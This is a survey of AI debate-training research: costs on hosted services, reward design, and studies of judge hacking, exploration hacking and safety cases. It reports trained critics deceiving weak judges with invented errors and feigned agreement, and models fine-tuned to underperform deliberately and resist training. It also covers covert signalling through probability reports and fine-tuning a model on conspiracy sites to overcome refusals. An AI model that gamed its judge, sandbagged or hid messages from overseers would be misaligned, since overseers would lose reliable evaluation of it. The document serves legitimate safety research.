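A debater with an assigned stance has to learn from speeches that defend wrong answers, and models often resist this. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a version of Llama already altered to refuse less, but it still refused to make text more persuasive until they trained it on conspiracy websites. Wang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to overcome refusals.

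Both groups tuned open-weight models. A managed tuning service may screen uploaded data and reject material that looks harmful, such as conspiracy texts. False claims about the plot of a science-fiction story are much less likely to be rejected. OpenAI's service accepted the transcripts that Arnesen and colleagues used to tune their judge, many of which contained arguments for wrong answers, but that model only had to read the false arguments, not learn to imitate them.

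Partial screening of the training data could damage a study more than outright rejection. If a filter removes 20% of the speeches for wrong answers and 2% of those for right ones, the tuned debater gets more practice defending right answers. Judge accuracy might then rise because of the filter. A researcher should count the accepted examples for each side and, if the counts differ, trim the larger set. A small trial upload would show early whether the task is suitable. Researchers who use a programmable service or their own hardware can see exactly which examples enter training, though a vendor's usage rules still apply.

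### A study for about $7,300

An outsider could now run a version of the Arnesen experiment in which the judge is also the weaker model. On Tinker, the debater could be Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the judge Qwen3.5-9B. The study would use 1,000 questions for training and 500 for testing, with no story appearing in both sets.

The researcher first tunes the judge on human verdicts, checks its calibration and leaves it fixed. Tuning on about 1,600 transcripts of 1,500 tokens each, with two passes through the data, costs about $7. The untuned debater then argues 2,500 debates, and the researcher tunes it on 2,500 winning speeches, half of which support wrong answers. Using the debater's own speeches avoids training on another vendor's outputs.

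Three rounds of preference tuning follow. Each round runs two branching debates per question, one for each side, and produces 6,000 pairs. The judge reads each finished debate in both orders. As in the original experiment, each round trains on all the pairs produced so far. Thinking Machines Lab's preference-learning example trains a separate reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, so a researcher who wants DPO may have to supply the loss function.

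The estimates below assume prompts of 8,000 tokens (mostly the story), speeches of 300 tokens and a judge that answers without reasoning first.

| Step for one debater | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | 2,500 debates, then two passes over 2,500 speeches | $91 |
| Collecting and judging pairs | 6,000 branching debates | $238 |
| Reference model's probabilities | 18,000 pairs | $134 |
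| Preference tuning | 6,000, 12,000 and 18,000 pairs | $705 |
| Total | | $1,168 |

Training a consultant on the same number of pairs costs about $1,070. Training both models three times with different random seeds costs roughly $6,700, and testing adds about $600. Most of the cost comes from processing the story repeatedly, so problems that fit in a few hundred tokens would be far cheaper.

To separate the effects of supervised and preference tuning, the tests should include debates between two original models, between two supervised models, and between two preference-tuned models. Double consultancy with the tuned consultants shows what training against an opponent adds. Giving a judge only the question shows how well it can guess the answer. At least two judges from other model families, none of them used in training, should read the same transcripts.

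The most informative debates pit a preference-tuned model against one with only supervised tuning. Suppose the judge is 75% accurate when both debaters have only supervised tuning. If accuracy rises to 85% when the preference-tuned model defends the right answer and falls only to 70% when it defends the wrong one, preference tuning has helped more in defending right answers. If accuracy falls to 60% instead, it has helped more in defending wrong ones. Average accuracy in debates between equally trained models might not show this difference.

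A further training run, costing about another $1,200, could keep the opponent fixed at its supervised version. Arcadia Alignment found that optimising the critic added little under best-of-N selection, and this run would test whether the same is true when training changes the weights.

If tuning changes the verdict on 15% of 500 test questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.15/500), or 1.7 percentage points. The study could then reliably detect a change of about five points, which is slightly larger than the change Arnesen and colleagues found. Running four debates per question, which the testing budget allows, would reduce the error somewhat.

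Three rounds of preference fine-tuning can show whether a little training to win debates helps or harms the judge, and whether a tuned debater can argue well for a wrong answer. They can't show where long training would lead, because training on saved preference pairs is unlikely to reinforce a strategy that is very rare in those pairs and can't reinforce one that is missing from them.

To measure proposer accuracy, the researcher would have to stop assigning answers. The proposer could write two solutions to each problem, a critic could criticize both, and the solution the judge scored higher would be the preferred one in the training pair. The loss stays the same, but the judge's scores could now train the proposer to favor wrong solutions. The researcher could check whether this had happened by comparing the proposer's solutions with an answer key.

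## Reinforcement learning of debaters through a hosted training service

Reinforcement learning avoids the stale data of preference fine-tuning because the current debaters write new debates before every update. But if a rarely used trick wins debates, training can also make the debaters use it routinely. Wells and colleagues (2026), a small team in a research mentoring programme, saw something similar in training runs on Tinker that cost about $250 each. Their debaters chose their own positions, unlike the debaters in the earlier training experiments on hidden stories.

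### One training step

The researcher's program picks a problem and runs several debates on it. One set of weights plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. In debate i, the judge's verdict gives the proposer a reward rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the critic gets 1 − rᵢ. The program then computes each debater's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average for the same role on the same problem. With r̄ as the proposer's average reward,

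proposer's advantage = rᵢ − r̄

critic's advantage = (1 − rᵢ) − (1 − r̄) = r̄ − rᵢ

The table shows four debates in which the judge mostly sided with the critic. The last two columns show what the advantages would be if the program compared both roles with one pooled average, which is always 0.5.

| Debate | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward | Proposer's advantage | Critic's advantage | Proposer's, pooled | Critic's, pooled |
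|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

Training with separate averages encourages the solution in debate 1 and the critique in debate 4. A pooled average would instead encourage ordinary critiques just because critics usually win, and would not encourage the best solution.

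The program sends the text and the advantages to Tinker, which computes the loss. Thinking Machines' *Importance Sampling* gives it as

loss = −Σ (p/q) × advantage

where the sum runs over the tokens the debater wrote, p is the probability the current weights give a token, and q is the probability recorded when the model wrote it. The two can differ slightly even before an update, and the ratio corrects for that. Suppose the solution in debate 1 contains a token with p = q = 0.20. It adds −0.25 to the loss. Raising p to 0.22 would change this to −0.275, so the update makes the token more likely. In debate 4, the advantage is negative and the same token would become less likely. Both roles contribute to a single update of the shared weights.

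Every token in a debater's text gets the same advantage, including tokens in sentences that had no effect on the verdict. The critic's advantage also depends on luck, because each critic in the group faces a different solution. The critic in debate 4 may have won only because its opponent made an obvious mistake. This noise averages out over many debates but slows learning. The Google DeepMind team reduced the problem by sampling several critiques of the same solution.

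Separate averages seem to matter a good deal in self-play. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained single models to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. Without a separate average for each role, the models gave up reasoning after about 200 updates and produced empty thinking sections. The researchers prevented this with a running average b for each role in each game, updated after every result R:

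b ← αb + (1 − α)R

advantage = R − b

The constant α sets how slowly the average changes. A running average over many problems would work less well for debate, because a good attempt at a hard problem could still score below the average. Wells and colleagues instead averaged over eight debates on the same problem. Grouping by role seemed to help in their small trials.

### Four ways to train a proposer

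Wells and colleagues used the two hardest levels of MATH, a public set of competition problems. The debaters were trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In a second set of runs, the judge was the original Qwen model, so judge and debaters started out equally capable.

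They compared four kinds of training:

- RLVR rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer, as an approximate ceiling.
- Consultancy rewarded the proposer for convincing the judge, with no critic.
- The two-speech debate added one critique.
- The four-speech debate also added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

Each debater reasoned privately before its first speech. The judge never saw the known answers, which the researchers used only for RLVR and for measuring progress.

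The team had also considered having two debaters propose rival solutions. Without assigned stances, the debaters often wrote essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued over irrelevant details. A critic assigned to assess one solution gives the judge a clearer dispute.

### Better proposers and worse verdicts

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in all the runs shown. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate ended up between consultancy and RLVR, as the team had expected. With the Qwen judge, the four methods gave similar results. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

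In the four-speech debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 updates, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof. In the four-speech debates, it also learned to begin by saying that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

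The proposers improved even while the judge was rejecting so many correct solutions because the update depends on differences within a group. The judge only needs to accept right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.70 and right solutions have an average advantage of +0.20. Later, a harsh critic cuts the acceptance rates to 20% and 5%. The judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 57.5%, but right solutions still have an average advantage of +0.075, so the proposer continues to learn from a weaker signal. If the critic won every debate, all the advantages would be zero and the proposer would learn nothing.

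Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, under which the critic always gains from a rejection, has no reason to be honest, and speaks last in both formats. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a spurious objection, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. The penalty looks harder to get right because somebody has to decide whether an objection was spurious. If the same weak judge decides, the proposer will have a reason to call every objection spurious. Wells and colleagues also worry that each fix might only lead to a subtler trick.

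### The bill

Each update used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems. A debate in the four-speech format has four speeches and two passages of private reasoning, each limited to 768 tokens. If all six reach the limit, a debate involves about 10,000 tokens of reading, 4,500 of writing and 8,000 of training. The table gives the cost of one update at the prices the team paid and at the November 2026 prices for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. The company recommends that model as the replacement for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

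| | Tokens per update | Original price per million | Original cost | November price per million | November cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 | $0.45 | $2.25 |
| Writing | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 | $1.335 | $2.67 |
| Training | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 | $1.177 | $4.71 |
| Total | | | $2.64 | | $9.63 |

Wells and colleagues round the original total to $2.50 per update, or $250 for a run of 100 updates and $3,000 for four set-ups with three runs each. Their first budget was too low by roughly a factor of ten because it left out the eight debates per problem.

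The same 12 runs would now cost about $11,600. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that on 17 July 2026 Tinker raised its prices by about 50% for reading and writing and about 10% for training, which adds roughly 27% for this mix of tokens. Most of the increase in the cost of the runs comes from the replacement model, which was already more expensive before July. Discounts for rereading the same text could save at most $1.80 per update. Inkling 2 Small, a far larger model on the same price list, would cost about $9.50 per update, so a researcher can keep costs down without using a small debater.

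These figures exclude the cost of the judge. If Qwen3-8B read 3,600 tokens and wrote 500 for each verdict, one vote per debate would add about $0.50 per update. Eight votes would add about $2 after the discount for rereading.

The team has since left Tinker to make its own changes for cheaper and faster training. Huynh estimates that renting hardware becomes cheaper than using Tinker for single-machine jobs once the processors are busy 40% to 50% of the time. Huynh's employer rents out such hardware, but the reasoning is sound because Tinker customers pay nothing while debugging, which saves little for a team that trains constantly. Tinker retired both the debater model and the Llama judge in June 2026, so nobody can now repeat the original runs there.

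### How much the runs can show

Wells and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence. The plots show one random seed, although other runs gave consistent results. The team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompt, testing the debate prompts on unmodified models until the proposer's rewards tracked its accuracy. This extra effort could explain part of debate's lead. The debate prompts also contained a note about seeking the truth, and the team didn't test them without it. The team also didn't compare the trained critic with a frozen one, so we can't tell from these runs whether training the critic helped.

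Kenton and colleagues also object that the Qwen model had largely mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, some of the rise in accuracy may have come from learning to finish within the limit, which is much easier than getting better at mathematics. Even a weak judge can notice that a solution stops halfway, which might be why consultancy with the Llama judge also improved the proposer.

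The limit might also help explain why the critic most often objected that solutions were incomplete. If many early solutions were cut short, this objection would often have been valid, and the critic could have kept using it after the proposer learned to finish. This conjecture is easy to test. A researcher can count unfinished solutions over the course of training and retest the first and last versions of the proposer with a much higher limit. If most of the gain disappears, the proposer mainly learned to write shorter solutions.

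The objection does less to weaken the finding about the critic. The Llama judge was far from perfect, and the critic learned to exploit its weakness within 100 updates, which is just as much a warning despite the length limit.

### Does a better judge slow down hacking?

The Qwen judge resisted the critic longer than the Llama judge did. This could be because it was a better judge or because it was closer in ability to the debaters. If the gap in ability determines how long a judge resists, a judge that is safe today becomes unsafe with a stronger debater, whereas a good judge might remain useful for longer if resistance depends on the judge's own ability.

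In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. The experiment had no critic, so it resembled consultancy. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The reward came from a frozen judge that saw the solution but not the known answer and replied "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. Wang tested 12 pairings of solver and judge, with two to four runs each.

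The main measure was the fooled fraction:

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

Here F is the share of wrong answers the judge currently accepts, and F₀ is the share it accepted at the start. If this share rises from 22% to 54%, then h = 0.32/0.78 = 0.41. The table shows the two comparisons that Wang chose in advance. AUROC is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Solver | Judge | Judge's size relative to solver | Judge's AUROC at the start | Updates until h reached 0.5 | h in updates 101–150 |
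|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 6.3 times | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 times | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.1 times | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.0 times | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

A judge's lead over the solver does not appear to protect it from being fooled. If it did, the 3B judge in the top row should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge below it, but the solver fooled it about 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison supports the same conclusion.

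Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUROC ended up less fooled (correlation −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Neither the judge's AUROC nor the gap clearly correlated with speed, and Wang concludes that 12 pairings can't formally separate the two explanations. Size was also a poor predictor across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters facing the 0.5B solver, the final fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

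These results don't contradict Kenton and colleagues, who write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. All but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the solver, and the exception came from a different model generation and solved problems about as well as the solver did. Judges that reason before they answer may also behave differently.

None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, and with the weakest judges accuracy collapsed, in one case from 33% to 2%. Rewarding the 1.5B solver for matching the known answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its poorer results in the pairings. The 0.5B solver showed no clear gain even when rewarded this way, so its flat accuracy is little evidence about the judges.

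Accuracy during training was misleading too. With the 3B judge, the 1.5B solver's accuracy rose by 23 points in 50 updates when it sampled its answers at random. With greedy decoding, where it always chose the most probable next token, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which was not significant. Training had mostly made the solver more consistent at giving answers it already tended to give. Debate researchers who report only randomly sampled answers could mistake this for learning.

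The wrong answers that succeeded looked ordinary. In one, the solver correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted it. Someone who searched the transcripts only for shouting or impersonation would have missed this kind of failure.

Wang's project took about 67 hours of processor time on A100 graphics cards, which would cost about $87 at the hourly price Huynh quotes for a larger version of the card. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. An outside researcher could add a critic to this design and test whether critiques that raise the judge's AUROC before training also delay hacking during training. Such a study should track how often the judge rejects right answers as well as how often it accepts wrong ones, because the critic in the debates on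 Tinker did harm by leading the judge to reject right answers.

### What the next run needs

The most important missing control is a frozen critic, which keeps its original weights and writes critiques in the same format while only the proposer learns. Existing evidence conflicts on how well this should work. Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments suggest that optimising the critic adds little. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with frozen critics called through an API did no better than training without a critic. Liu and colleagues also found that self-play beat training against fixed opponents, though in games whose rules decide the winner, so a stronger opponent can't win by fooling a judge.

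The table shows the price of a set of comparisons at the November rates for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, excluding the judge. The token limits and number of debates are the same as before, and every debate has four speeches.

| Training | Cost of 100 updates | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | $250 | How much the proposer can learn from known answers |
| Consultancy | $250 | What the judge teaches without a critic |
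| Frozen critic | $710 | What criticism adds |
| Trained critic that speaks last | $960 | What training the critic adds |
| Trained critic, simultaneous final statements | $960 | Whether the last word causes the false rejections |

Three runs of each would cost about $9,400. The multi-agent example in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* supports matches between different versions of a model, so a frozen critic should need little new code.

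Running several seeds matters because the timing of hacking varies widely. Of four of Wang's runs with the same solver and the 7B judge, three reached an h of 0.5 after 51, 88 and 90 updates, and the fourth had not reached it by update 150. Even with three seeds, a study can detect only fairly large effects. If final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 2 × √(2/3), or 1.6 points, and the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 4.6 points. A researcher who can't afford more seeds could drop the last row of the table and spend the money on repeating the frozen and trained critics.

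If the debaters write their final statements simultaneously and the judge sees them in random order, the critic can't tailor its last attack to the proposer's closing words. But the critic could still agree at first and attack at the end. During training, the proposer may learn to expect this and use its closing statement to defend the solution. If it doesn't, the researcher could forbid new objections in the final round.

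A second judge, which plays no part in the rewards, should evaluate debates saved throughout training. If it accepts correct solutions that the training judge rejects, the critic has probably learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the training judge. Agreement between the judges is less informative, because they can share a weakness. Wang showed Llama 3.2 3B the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge had little effect on Llama, but some that had fooled the larger ones also fooled Llama. The known answers therefore remain the main test, and the second judge helps explain the failures they reveal.

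The task should also be hard enough that the starting model has room to improve even without a tight limit on its reasoning. Tripling the 768-token limit would nearly triple the cost if the debaters used all of it, taking the full set of runs to roughly $27,000. Choosing harder problems with short solutions would be cheaper. Before paying for any training, the researcher can sample the starting model with low and high limits. If accuracy is much better with the high limit, the problems are measuring how briefly the model can reason, and a different set would be a better use of the budget.

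## Which questions still require weight training, and of which models

In the debate runs on Tinker, the critic learned within 100 updates to make the judge reject correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model at Google DeepMind, kept the critiques short, and found that the judge's verdicts remained reliable. Their experiment is the best available check on the cheaper methods, though outside researchers can't repeat it exactly.

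### Debate training at Google DeepMind

The debaters shared one set of weights, all trainable, from a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, and were split evenly between training and validation. The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The debaters' model started slightly below that but soon surpassed it.

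Peak validation accuracy was 72.6% when the judge read only the solution, 74.7% when it also read a critique, and 77.3% with RLVR. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

So the critic recovered 45% of the accuracy lost by replacing the answer key with a judge. This percentage is uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences and the RLVR figure comes from a single run. The share would be 66% if RLVR's accuracy were at the lower end of that run's 95% interval, and 34% if it were equally far above the estimate. The real uncertainty is larger, because the intervals treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

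The critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more than the two-point gain. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Someone training on a task with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop, so a method that stays accurate when they train too long is very useful.

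Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the judge-only learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower updates could delay judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't test this explanation. A judge-only run at the lower learning rate, continued long enough to make up for the slower training, would help test it.

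### Weaker judges, misleading prompts and short critiques

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, one critique slowed the hacking, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. Final accuracy with the rebuttal nearly matched that of the standard judge with one critique. In the transcripts, however, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations.

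In another set of runs, the prompt told the proposer to give a wrong final answer. It obeyed at first, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction. Late in training, it solved problems normally, and its peak accuracy was about as high as with the ordinary prompt. This also happened without a critic, so the rewards alone overrode the instruction. The critic again kept the judge reliable for longer. When the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors throughout training, yet the proposer still improved. However, an instruction in a prompt is a mild test, because a model can learn to ignore it.

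All of these results depended on the word limits for critiques. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed without these limits. They consider judge hacking the default result of debate training with current models. They could find out which limits worked because they had an answer key. On a task without one, a researcher might notice the critic winning almost every debate but would find subtler failures harder to see.

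### Does the critic need training?

The selection results from Arcadia Alignment suggest that the critic does not need to be optimised. Kenton and colleagues concluded from their unsuccessful runs with frozen critics that the proposer and critic must train together. These findings are compatible because a proposer that trains against one frozen critic for a whole run can learn which errors that critic misses, while selecting among ten solutions does not let the proposer learn anything.

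The prompts might also explain the difference. If the frozen critics had DeepMind's default prompt, which told them to confirm correct solutions, they would have kept conceding, while Arcadia's critic had to attack from the start. A frozen critic prompted to attack might therefore do nearly as well as a trained one. An outsider could test this on an open-weight model.

Training a critic also has a limit that selection wouldn't reveal. The DeepMind team froze the proposer and trained a critic using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it learned much more slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. Better critics may therefore add little until the judge improves.

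### Tricks that work on every question

Unlike selection, training can teach a proposer a general trick for winning the judge's approval, and the DeepMind experiments suggest that it does so easily. The researchers repeated some runs with only a fifth of the training problems. The proposer trained with RLVR did much better on its training problems than on new ones, and this gap was smaller when the proposer was trained with the judge. Learning to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems more readily than learning mathematics did, presumably because a proposer can exploit the same weakness in a judge on many problems.

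Outside researchers can test a judge against known tricks without training a model. But to find out which tricks a debater will discover unprompted, they have to train one, and hosted open-weight models are enough to start with.

### Long runs and rare behaviour

Only training can show whether gains last. Kenton and colleagues report progress as a fraction of the run rather than a number of updates, so their run length is hard to match. At the price estimated earlier for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Tinker, 1,000 updates with a trained critic would cost about $9,600, excluding the judge. A funded group could afford that, but running two methods with three seeds each would cost nearly $58,000.

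Training can also make rare behaviour common, but the behaviour has to appear at least once before a reward can strengthen it. With 512 debates per update, a trick that appears in one solution out of 10,000 would turn up about five times in 100 updates. A laboratory running 50,000 debates per update would see it about five times in every update. Small runs by outside researchers may therefore miss tricks that a large run would find.

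A researcher can get around this by planting the behaviour. They could use supervised fine-tuning to teach a proposer to impersonate the judge in 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of its solutions, then run debate training with and without a critic and compare how quickly the behaviour spreads. This would measure how well a protocol suppresses a known trick, though it wouldn't reveal which rare tricks a particular frontier model already has.

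### Do honest habits carry over?

Kenton and colleagues care about debate training mainly because rewarding a model for one kind of cheating may make it more willing to cheat elsewhere. They trained and tested only on mathematics, so they have not shown that debate prevents this.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues offer some evidence on transfer between topics. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on every subject, then trained it in debates for 256 updates using LoRA. During the debates, they prompted the model to keep answering health questions wrongly and to answer all others normally. Its accuracy recovered much more slowly on health than on the other subjects, and longer debates widened the difference.

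Training on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health questions. The model was not fooling the judge, which usually penalised the wrong answers. When the researchers trained only on other subjects, accuracy on health barely rose. When they removed the instruction and repeated this training, the improvement carried over almost completely. With equal numbers of health and other questions, accuracy on both improved at the same, slower rate. Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting. It suggests that good behaviour can carry over between topics by default, but that a model which begins to reason differently about one topic may need separate training on it.

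The experiment shows how much an outsider can learn from an open-weight model, but not whether a frontier model would split its behaviour the same way without being told to. In deployment, nobody would know in advance which topics to add to the training data.

### What a safety case would need

Some of these questions come from the theory of what debate training would have to achieve. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI research agent that works inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument requires that training has taught both debaters to play about as well as they can, and that such play produces mostly correct answers. Continued training must then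 keep the error rate low during deployment, and the setting must tolerate the errors that remain. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life. If that is right, small experiments that expose a bad protocol before a laboratory adopts it also belong in the safety case.

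The requirement about good play is hard to check because training can settle into a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from a small change in strategy. The safety case needs something close to a global equilibrium, where neither gains from any change. In the DeepMind runs, Kenton and colleagues tested debaters against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear sign of cycles. This is evidence that training settled, but comparing only neighbouring checkpoints could miss a critic that slowly loses the ability to catch the errors of much earlier proposers.

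Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the proposer and training the critic further as another check. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer probably wasn't holding back better answers. On Tinker, 100 updates would cost roughly $750. But the test is unreliable if the critic also holds back, which may happen when it shares the proposer's weights.

### Arguments too tangled to judge

The prime-counting example from 2018 assumed that the critic could always find the false half of a claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it can't. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and the proposer claims that the number is prime. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime,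 so they know at least one range contains a factor, but neither can find out which. The critic can only guess, and after each guess the proposer can divide the chosen range again. This is called an obfuscated argument, and such arguments have arisen naturally in experiments.

In the proposed solution, the critic gives a probability that each part of the argument is true and no longer has to find the flaw. The proposer then has to say which probability is wrong and in which direction. If one of ten parts is false and neither side knows which, the critic can give each part a 90% probability. The proposer gains little because it can't find a serious mistake in those probabilities.

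This method also rejects correct arguments that depend too delicately on their parts. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of its 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a false one. If the proposer had said that 50 papers support the claim, one mistake could reverse the conclusion, and the critic's chance might be only 2%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call arguments of the sturdier kind stable. (Three of the authors later found and corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.)

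Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, turn this into a simpler protocol. The critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or picks one part to dispute further. If ρ measures the argument's sensitivity and the debate goes d levels deep, the critic catches a false claim with probability of at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ

If ρ is 4, which is about right for the 66 papers, and there are three levels, one debate has a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 debates would then catch it with 95% probability, while checking every branch would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

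In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The 2025 protocol has a weaker guarantee because the critic's best strategy depends on the proposer's. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train, but their argument is theoretical. University researchers can test such claims by training models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models on the 2025 protocol, with long-text questions that have checkable answers. We can learn little about obfuscation from the DeepMind debates, because the critic attacked a whole solution and the debaters never split a dispute into smaller ones.

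Anyone can begin to measure stability with unmodified models. They can ask a model for an argument in parts, change the truth of a few parts, and see whether the conclusion changes. But testing whether training drives proposers towards obfuscated arguments requires changing weights.

A correct verdict doesn't control everything a debater communicates. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a protocol in which a debater reports probabilities and loses only if one is clearly wrong. The debater can shift each number slightly, within the permitted error, to convey information about something else. The amount of information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without the debater losing, and accuracy scores would not detect it.

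### Models that avoid exploring

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries, so a model could steer its own training by never trying certain behaviour. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform deliberately on biosecurity or AI research tasks. The models then resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks while keeping their abilities on related ones. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions, or adding noise to their weights, could reveal the resistance. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the hidden abilities. The researchers published the weights, so others can try debate on the same models. They found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they know enough about their training, but this doesn't show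 that such a model could keep holding back throughout a real training run.

Brown and colleagues tested a simpler habit in a debate by fine-tuning a critic, Llama 3.1 8B, to accept false health claims even though it had the knowledge to reject them. The critic at first caught 8% of the false claims. After 6,380 training steps with a perfect judge, it caught about 74% and was still improving, while a critic without the habit had levelled off near 90%. The gap was larger with weaker judges. This is worrying because debate relies on weak judges, although the critic had a trained habit and was not deliberately resisting training.

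### The access each question needs

The table lists the minimum access needed to get a useful answer to each question. Several questions appear twice because experiments on an open-weight model can show that something is possible, but only a frontier model's developer can find out whether it happens in that model.

| Question | Least access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do length, order or tone sway the judge? | Unmodified models | The judge's weights don't change in training, so its biases are there to measure beforehand. |
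| Are the arguments that models write stable? | Unmodified models | Researchers can alter parts of an argument and see whether the conclusion changes. |
| Does favouring high-scoring answers soon lower accuracy? | Selection | Ranking a pool of answers shows which ones the judge would reward. |
| Does a known trick work on new questions? | Prompts | Researchers can tell a model to use the trick. |
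| Does training the critic help? | Hosted training of open-weight models | The proposer needs time to learn a frozen critic's weaknesses. |
| Which general tricks do debaters discover? | Hosted training of open-weight models | Selection carries nothing from one question to the next. |
| Do gains last over many updates? | Hosted training of open-weight models | Both debaters change as training goes on. |
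| Can training spread very rare behaviour? | Hosted training of open-weight models | Best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely. |
| Do honest habits carry over to other topics? | Hosted training of open-weight models | The habits have to be in the weights before anyone can test them elsewhere. |
| Do the debaters settle down or go in cycles? | Hosted training of open-weight models | The test needs checkpoints from throughout training. |
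| Does training favour obfuscated arguments? | Hosted training of open-weight models | Rewards may make them more common than they were at the start. |
| Can debate overcome a planted habit of not exploring? | Hosted training of open-weight models | Researchers can create the habit by fine-tuning and then try to remove it. |
| Does a particular frontier model avoid exploring by itself? | Training the frontier model | The answer depends on that model's dispositions and what it knows about its training. |
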